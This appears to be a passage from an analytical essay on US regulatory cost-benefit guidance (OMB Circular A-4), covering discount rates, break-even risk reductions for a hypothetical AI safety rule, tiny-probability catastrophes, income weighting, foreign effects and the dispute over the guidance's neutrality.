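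A hypothetical AI safety rule costs $1 billion now and is meant to avert a $1 trillion loss in 30 years. At a 2 percent discount rate, that loss has a present value of $552 billion, so the rule covers its cost if it cuts the probability of the loss by about 0.18 percentage points. The required cut rises to 0.24 points at 3 percent and 0.76 points at 7 percent. The table shows what share of the risk the rule must remove, which depends on how likely the loss was to begin with.

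| Chance of the loss without the rule | At 2 percent | At 3 percent | At 7 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 percent | 36% | 49% | Cannot break even |
| 1 percent | 18% | 24% | 76% |
| 10 percent | 1.8% | 2.4% | 7.6% |

The choice of Circular matters most for someone who thinks the chance is around 1 percent and that the rule would remove perhaps a third of it. That person would approve the rule at discount rates of 2 and 3 percent and reject it at 7. The choice doesn't change the decision for someone who puts the chance at 10 percent, provided the rule works even moderately well, because that person will approve it at any of these rates. Someone who puts the chance at 0.1 percent will reject the rule at all of them, since even removing the whole risk wouldn't be enough to justify it.

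No agreed probability exists for the first column, and some economists doubt that one can. John Kay and Mervyn King, whom Phillips-Robins quotes, hold that giving probabilities for pandemics or "our subjection to robots" misleads everyone, and that we can talk about such things only in stories. Phillips-Robins answers with Milton Friedman's argument that people act as if they had probabilities whether they admit it or not, so an official who declines to regulate has in effect bet that the danger is too small to justify the cost.

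That seems right, but the bet shows only which side of the break-even threshold the official is on. This is a reason to publish the threshold, so that readers can see what they would have to believe to support the rule. They would still need evidence that the rule works, because a threshold of 0.24 points sounds easy to meet but a rule that does nothing would still miss it.

The threshold also depends on the time frame. If the catastrophe would cost a further $100 billion a year for the following century, the required cut in probability falls to 0.03 points at a 2 percent discount rate, 0.06 at 3 percent and 0.31 at 7 percent. At 3 percent, including these later costs changes the threshold by more than switching to a 2 percent rate does. OMB wrote in a note to the 2023 text that an analysis of averting a catastrophe may consider long-run effects, including those on future generations. It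 also told agencies not to shorten the period they study merely because later effects are uncertain. Under the 2003 Circular, an agency could argue that a century of damage is an "important" effect, but that text has no such note to support the argument.

Winter and colleagues welcomed the note in the draft but asked for a minimum time frame and a statement that "important" and "likely" effects include catastrophes of very low probability. Without that statement, an agency could drop a disaster from its analysis because it is unlikely. The final text kept both words and set no minimum time frame.

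They also suggested a discount rate of zero for irreversible harms, which would lower the threshold in the original example to 0.1 points. They reasoned that we discount a resource because we could invest it and have more later, which isn't possible when the resource is gone for good. The premise is sound, but an agency could act on it more precisely by letting the value of the lost resource rise as it becomes scarcer and discounting the rule's other effects as usual.

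They also present Britain's discount rate as a model of proper caution about catastrophic risk, because it includes an allowance for the chance that a disaster wipes out all the returns from a policy. This seems to me to support the opposite conclusion. The allowance raises the rate, since a benefit that may never arrive is worth less today. That is sensible for a road scheme, but when a rule is meant to make the disaster less likely, the allowance reduces the value placed on its benefit because of the danger the rule addresses.

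These sums may soon have a practical use. Three major proposals to regulate frontier AI were before Congress in early December 2026, and each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Since Commerce is subject to Order 12866, the regulator's significant rules would presumably have to follow the restored Circular unless the statute provided otherwise. A rule with small direct costs might escape full analysis, so Winter and colleagues wanted OMB to require one for any rule that could raise or lower catastrophic risk.

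### Tiny probabilities of vast losses

If a loss is big enough, almost any reduction in its probability will justify almost any cost. The judge and legal scholar Richard Posner put the cost of human extinction at $600 trillion or more. At that figure, a $1 billion rule is justified if it cuts an immediate risk of extinction by one in 600,000. Posner's example, which Phillips-Robins retells, was the particle accelerator. Some scientists had suggested that a collision might produce a "strangelet", a clump of quarks that could collapse the Earth. The chance was extremely small, but if the loss was large enough, regulators should perhaps have banned accelerators. Philosophers call this reasoning Pascal's mugging, because anyone can extract a concession by naming a big enough disaster.

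*How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes* argues for basing catastrophe policy on standard cost-benefit analysis, which it finds already supports many preventive measures. It says the argument from future people "overshoots" because it would have governments impose extreme costs on the living for minuscule reductions in risk, which voters would not accept.

But standard analysis can also justify too much regulation of catastrophic risks. As of 2022, agencies typically valued a statistical life at $10 million to $12 million, according to OMB. At $11 million, a rule that costs $1 billion must save 91 lives on average to break even. In a country of 340 million people, cutting the chance of everyone dying at once by about one in 3.7 million would be enough. That calculation doesn't count unborn people, and either version of the Circular permits it. If the deaths would come in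 30 years, a 3 percent discount rate raises the required reduction to one in 1.5 million, which is still far too small for an agency to measure.

One remedy is to ignore probabilities below some cut-off, but Phillips-Robins shows why this is awkward. A 99.999 percent chance of saving a million lives is plainly better than a certainty of saving one. A slightly lower chance of saving many times more lives looks better still. After enough such steps, the chance of success is minute, and anyone who rejects the last option has to say which step was wrong.

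Phillips-Robins prefers a reply about evidence, and I think it is the stronger one. Analysts know roughly what rules of a given kind usually achieve. An estimate far outside that range is more likely to contain an error, so they should give it less weight. In some models, the discount for error grows so fast that a policy's expected value falls as its claimed payoff rises. A claim that a rule will save billions of lives needs much more evidence than a claim that it will save ten, for which modest evidence is enough.

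A rule meant to prevent one catastrophe can also make another more likely. AI might destroy humanity, but it might also design cures for the worst diseases, so a rule that slows its development could delay a defence against the next pandemic. If that delay raises the chance of everyone dying by one in 3.7 million, it cancels the benefit in the example above. An agency that counts tiny probabilities in favour of its rule also has to count those against it, and with numbers this small it will rarely know which are larger.

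The benefits may be smaller than claimed. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, argues that common calculations ignore the other dangers humanity faces. Preventing extinction from one cause is worth less if another is likely to cause it soon after. He also objects to calculations that treat a cut in this century's risk as a cut in the risk over all future time. These corrections greatly affect calculations that count trillions of future people, but have much less effect on the one based on 340 million living people.

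Phillips-Robins would have agencies calculate the expected benefit first. If that benefit rests on a very small probability of a very large loss, the agency would also make a plausible written case for it. For an AI rule, the agency would explain how a model could cause the disaster and at what point the rule would stop it. An agency that can't do this has little reason to trust its probability estimate, even if the break-even figure is very low.

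## Income weights, effects abroad and the dispute over neutrality

A rule's net benefits are a total over many people, so an analyst must decide whom to include and whether a dollar counts the same for all of them. Under the 2003 Circular every dollar counts equally, and the agency describes separately who gains and who loses. A positive total passes what economists call the Kaldor-Hicks test, meaning that the winners could fully compensate the losers and still be better off, though nobody has to pay the compensation. The usual defence, as Dudley explains in *Ensuring Durability and Objectivity in Regulatory Analysis* (2025), is that nearly everyone should end up better off if agencies consistently choose the options with the largest totals and the same people don't lose every time.

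### Income weights

In 2023 OMB offered agencies another way to add up. An extra $100 probably matters more to a poor person than to a rich one, so an agency could multiply each income group's net benefits by a weight before summing them:

weight = (group's median income / US median income)^(−1.4)

OMB also used the 1.4 figure for risk aversion. A group with half the national median income gets a weight of 2.64, and a group with twice the median gets 0.38.

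Suppose a rule costs the richer of these groups $100 million and benefits the poorer one by $60 million. The table shows how the result depends on the exponent.

| Exponent | Gain to poorer group | Cost to richer group | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (equal dollars) | $60 million | $100 million | −$40 million |
| 0.25 | $71 million | $84 million | −$13 million |
| 1 | $120 million | $50 million | $70 million |
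| 1.4 (2023 Circular) | $158 million | $38 million | $120 million |

The rule passes at any exponent above about 0.37. Weights can also count against a rule. If a rule gives the richer group cleaner air worth $100 million and raises the poorer group's bills by $20 million, it has a net benefit of $80 million when dollars count equally and a net loss of $15 million when they are weighted.

Weighting was optional. An agency that used weights could present the weighted figure as its main estimate or as a supplement, but it also had to publish the unweighted total and the net benefits for each group.

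OMB made an exception to income weighting for deaths. Agencies use one value of a statistical life, such as the $11 million in the earlier example, whatever the incomes of the people a rule protects. People with half the median income would pay less than average for the same cut in risk, which implies a value of about $4.2 million on OMB's assumptions. Multiplying that by their income weight of 2.64 gives $11 million, so weighting the $11 million would adjust for their income twice.

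In *Guidance Is Not Enough* (2025), Lisa Robinson, a Harvard specialist in benefit-cost analysis, rejects the idea that using a single value of life amounts to income weighting. One of her objections is that the result misleads if the agency doesn't weight costs as well. For example, a safety rule might add $800 to the bills of each person with half the median income and cut that person's risk of death by one in 10,000. At $11 million a life, the benefit is $1,100 and the rule passes. At $4.2 million, the benefit is only $420, so the people it protects would rather keep their money. An agency that also weighted the $800 would count it as about $2,100 and would reject a rule that the traditional method would impose on poor people.

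Donald Kenkel, a Cornell economist who was chief economist at the Council of Economic Advisers in 2019 and 2020, makes the most detailed case against the weights. He argues that the studies behind the 1.4 exponent mostly show how the value of money changes for one person, for example when that person takes risks, and can't show how one person's gain compares with another's loss. The exponent is therefore, in his view, a value judgement about inequality. That seems right, but OMB made the same kind of judgement in 2003 when it argued that a low discount rate would be unfair because later generations will be richer.

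Kenkel also calculated weights of 0.186 for the richest fifth of Americans and 10.739 for the poorest fifth. With those weights, taking $1,000 from the richest fifth to deliver $20 to the poorest counts as an improvement, because the loss is worth $186 and the gain $215. The weights depend heavily on how the analyst measures income. Kenkel's imply that the poorest fifth has about 18 percent of the median income and the richest fifth about 330 percent. OMB told agencies to count income after taxes and government transfers, which narrows the gap. If the true figures were 40 and 250 percent, the transfer would have to deliver $77 to count as an improvement, so more than nine tenths of the money could still be lost.

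Government can usually help people at lower cost by giving them cash. Kenkel cites a textbook estimate that it costs taxpayers $1.50 to $2.00 to get $1 to a recipient of public benefits. A rule that spends $10 to deliver the same $1 is a poor way to help anyone if Congress would otherwise make the transfer. Kenkel doubts that Congress wants to redistribute that much. He cites research finding that an exponent of about 0.25 would explain the actual federal income tax. The rule in the table fails at that value.

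An agency that accepts the 1.4 still needs to know who pays. A manufacturer may pass a cost on to customers through prices, to workers through wages or to owners through profits, and Robinson notes that researchers know little about how the costs of smaller rules divide among these groups. In the table's example, if more than about $53 million of the $100 million cost reaches the poorer group, the rule fails even with OMB's weights. Few agencies could say with confidence whether the poorer group's share of a rule's cost was above such a threshold.

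### Effects outside the United States

The 2003 Circular tells agencies to focus on benefits and costs to US citizens and residents, and to report effects beyond the country's borders separately. In 2023 OMB kept this as the usual starting point but listed four cases in which an agency might include foreigners living abroad in its main estimate:

- Effects on them are a useful stand-in for effects on Americans that are hard to measure.
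- Effects on them are a useful stand-in for national interests, such as security or diplomacy.
- A rule based on worldwide effects may encourage other countries to act as well.
- A legal obligation requires or supports a worldwide calculation.

An agency that counted benefits to foreigners generally had to count foreigners' compliance costs too. It also had to estimate the effects on Americans separately, unless it had no practical and reasonably accurate way to do so.

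OMB's example was climate change. Agencies have put a dollar value on the damage from emissions since 2008, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2025). In 2021 an interagency group that OMB co-chaired recommended a figure that counts damage worldwide. It thought the available models left out too much of the damage to Americans to give a usable domestic figure, and that using a worldwide one might persuade other countries to cut their emissions.

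A hypothetical rule costs $500 million and prevents 10 million tons of emissions. Each ton would do $100 of damage worldwide, including $15 to Americans. The rule has a net benefit of $500 million if the analysis counts effects on everyone, but a net cost of $350 million if it counts only effects on Americans. Americans would break even if the rule led other countries to cut about 23 million more tons. An agency that relies on the third of OMB's cases is in effect assuming a response of about that size, and it ought to explain why.

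In *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship* (2026), Joseph Cordes, an economist at George Washington University, suggests asking how much Americans would pay to benefit people elsewhere. He reads the research as showing that they would pay something, but less than a dollar, for each dollar of benefit. The rule in the example breaks even if they would pay 41 cents per dollar. This approach bases the analysis on American preferences without assuming that Americans are indifferent to people abroad.

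Susan Dudley, who once headed OIRA, found most of the four cases reasonable but objected that an agency could leave out the domestic figure and so hide a net loss to the United States from the public. The April 2023 draft would have allowed this even where a separate figure was "misleading or confusing". OMB dropped those words from the final text but kept the exception for effects that agencies could not separate, with greenhouse gases as the example. An agency could have met most of Dudley's objection by publishing a rough domestic estimate and listing what it omitted.

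President Trump's energy order of January 20, 2025, Executive Order 14154, directed agencies to make their estimates of the value of greenhouse gas emissions consistent with the 2003 Circular, as far as the law permits. The 2023 Circular was still in force that day. The instruction covered both discount rates and the choice between domestic and international effects. The order does not forbid global estimates, but it requires agencies to report global effects separately "whenever evaluated", according to the text in Ballotpedia's *Executive Order* (2025).

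Agencies may seldom put a dollar value on emissions at all. OMB's *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154 Entitled Unleashing American Energy* (2025) predicts that the circumstances requiring them to do so "will be few to none". This matters more than whether they count domestic or global damage, because an agency that assigns no value to emissions also leaves out the harm to Americans.

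Whether an analysis counts losses abroad also matters for rules against other disasters that cross borders. Suppose the $1 trillion loss in the earlier AI example is only the American part of a $4 trillion worldwide loss. At a 3 percent discount rate, counting the worldwide loss lowers the risk reduction the rule needs to break even from 0.24 to 0.06 percentage points.

### What the peer reviewers advised

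OMB's contractor recruited nine outside experts to review the draft in the summer of 2023. One of them, University of Kentucky economist Glenn Blomquist, collected their advice in *What OIRA Peer Reviewers Advised Regarding Notable Proposed Updates to Circular A-4* (2025).

| Reviewer | Income weights | Effects abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Joseph Aldy | Weighted totals risk becoming a "black box" | Explain why they count and how other countries will learn of it |
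| Blomquist | Supplementary estimate only | Main estimate for US citizens and residents |
| Cary Coglianese | Supplementary estimate only | Report separately, where reliable |
| Cordes | Show effects by group and leave weighting to decision-makers | Report separately, with the global total as an upper bound |
| Scott Farrow | Keep out of the main estimate | Show domestic and foreign effects both separately and together |
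| Kenneth Gillingham | Allow, but not as the main estimate | Allow a global main estimate if a domestic one isn't feasible |
| William Pizer | Too early to emphasise, especially in the main estimate | Focus on the US by default, with global estimates for stated reasons |
| Christina Romer | Show costs and benefits by group before weighting | No comment |
| W. Kip Viscusi | Delete the section | Main estimate for the US, with global benefits added for climate |

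Blomquist concludes that OMB ignored a near consensus on weights, scope and the discount rate, which most reviewers wanted to be higher than in the draft. He is right about weights, since nobody on the panel argued for making a weighted total the main estimate and OMB's final text still allowed it. The text let agencies choose their primary estimate, provided the weighted one was at least as informative, so Cordes is wrong that OMB made them present the unweighted results as primary.

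His argument about scope is weaker. Gillingham and Pizer both accepted global main estimates in some circumstances, and Gillingham warned that a simple domestic figure could mislead because it leaves out how other countries respond. Most of the panel wanted to see domestic and foreign effects side by side, which OMB also recommended wherever an agency could separate them.

The reviewers were cautious about risk aversion. Pizer thought risk neutrality a reasonable assumption for most analyses, Gillingham wanted certainty equivalents mainly in secondary estimates, and Romer feared they would be too hard to calculate. Coglianese suggested showing results both ways. The panel mostly liked the guidance on effects that agencies can't quantify. On baselines, Gillingham would assume that companies fully comply with a rule unless evidence suggests otherwise, while Coglianese warned against making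 that assumption too readily. Romer asked whether the more elaborate baselines would pass a cost-benefit test.

Many reviewers and some of the revision's harshest critics wanted agencies to do more to show how benefits and costs fall on different groups. Dudley called most of the new guidance on distribution "generally sound" and overdue. Kenkel wanted agencies to discuss distribution routinely, which OMB had considered requiring but decided against. The restored Circular has only a brief passage on the subject, so the reversal also removed guidance that people on both sides had welcomed.

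### Neutrality and durability

In her comment on the draft, Dudley argued that parts of it seemed designed "to steer analytical results to support this administration's policy preferences". A lower discount rate, the counting of climate benefits worldwide and a longer list of reasons to regulate all make rules easier to justify. She also counted more than 70 places where OMB had qualified its instructions with words such as "feasible" or "appropriate", compared with fewer than 10 in the 2003 guidance. This latitude could allow an agency to try several methods and feature the one that favoured its rule.

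Kenkel calls the 2023 Circular a political document. His best evidence is President Biden's first-day memorandum, which asked for a review process that would "affirmatively promote regulations". He also quotes K. Sabeel Rahman, a senior OIRA official under Biden, who described the changes as an attempt to "reimagine analytical frameworks". But Rahman said the purpose was to match current understanding of economic and social policy, which isn't the same as wanting more rules.

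OMB replied that every total uses weights, because counting every dollar equally is also a choice. It therefore called the term "unweighted" inaccurate. Executive Order 12866 supports OMB here, since it lists "distributive impacts; and equity" among the advantages agencies should consider when they maximise net benefits. In 2003, however, OMB described the most efficient option as the one with the largest net benefits "ignoring distributional effects".

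Counting every dollar equally, whoever gains or loses it, is a value choice. But the resulting total shows whether the winners could compensate the losers, and analysts can calculate it without agreeing on how quickly weights should fall as income rises. A weighted total can still be useful alongside it. The problem in 2023 was that each agency decided, rule by rule, whether to use weights and which total to feature. OMB could have removed much of the suspicion by making that choice in advance for all rules.

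Supporters also argued that the 2003 text had fallen behind the research. Cordes gave the draft "high marks" for its coverage of the literature, and Robinson thought theory and practice had advanced substantially in twenty years. Kenkel answers that many of the disputed ideas are old. Economists were discussing distributional weights in 1968, and the growth model behind one approach to discounting dates from 1928. He grants that behavioural economics is newer, but doesn't think it is settled enough to justify rules.

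Dudley had warned that a text seen as partisan would encourage the next administration to write its own. She now describes the reversal as "not unexpected" and not unreasonable, because the 2003 version is arguably closer to what the reviewers advised. Her prediction came true, but this is limited evidence that perceived partisanship caused the reversal. The new administration revoked dozens of Biden's orders within hours of taking office, and it might well have discarded a more cautious Circular too. The reviewers had not asked for the 2003 text to be restored, and Gillingham expressly advised against returning to its discount rates of 3 and 7 percent.

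Cordes still finds the 2003 Circular useful but thinks OMB could have improved it by keeping some of the 2023 revision. He objects to income weights mainly because they combine efficiency and fairness in one number, when officials need to see each separately. Robinson is more concerned with whether agencies can carry out any version. She notes that they often ignored the 2003 requirements, including those on distribution, and that few universities teach benefit-cost analysis in depth. She also worries about the effect of the Trump administration's staff cuts on the small group of economists who do this work. If she is right, a future Circular will change little unless agencies have the people and data to follow it.

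Graham and Noe expect some of the Biden-era ideas to return, perhaps in modified form. They assess whether global climate benefits and distributional analysis, among other ideas, will last. They also agree with Revesz that benefit-cost analysis is not inherently for or against regulation.

Greg Leiserson's 2026 proposal to exempt tax and transfer rules from the analysis would avoid the dispute over weights where it is sharpest. Suppose a rule takes $100 million from people with twice the median income and delivers $95 million to people with half of it. The rule has a net loss of $5 million if all dollars count equally, but a net gain of $213 million under OMB's weights. As Farrow pointed out in his review, transfers cancel out only if everyone's dollars count equally, so the choice of weights determines the result before the agency has studied any other effect. Those who want redistribution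 left to taxes and public benefits could accept the exemption as readily as those who favour weights. But many safety and environmental rules also shift money between rich and poor, and agencies would still have to decide how to count those shifts.
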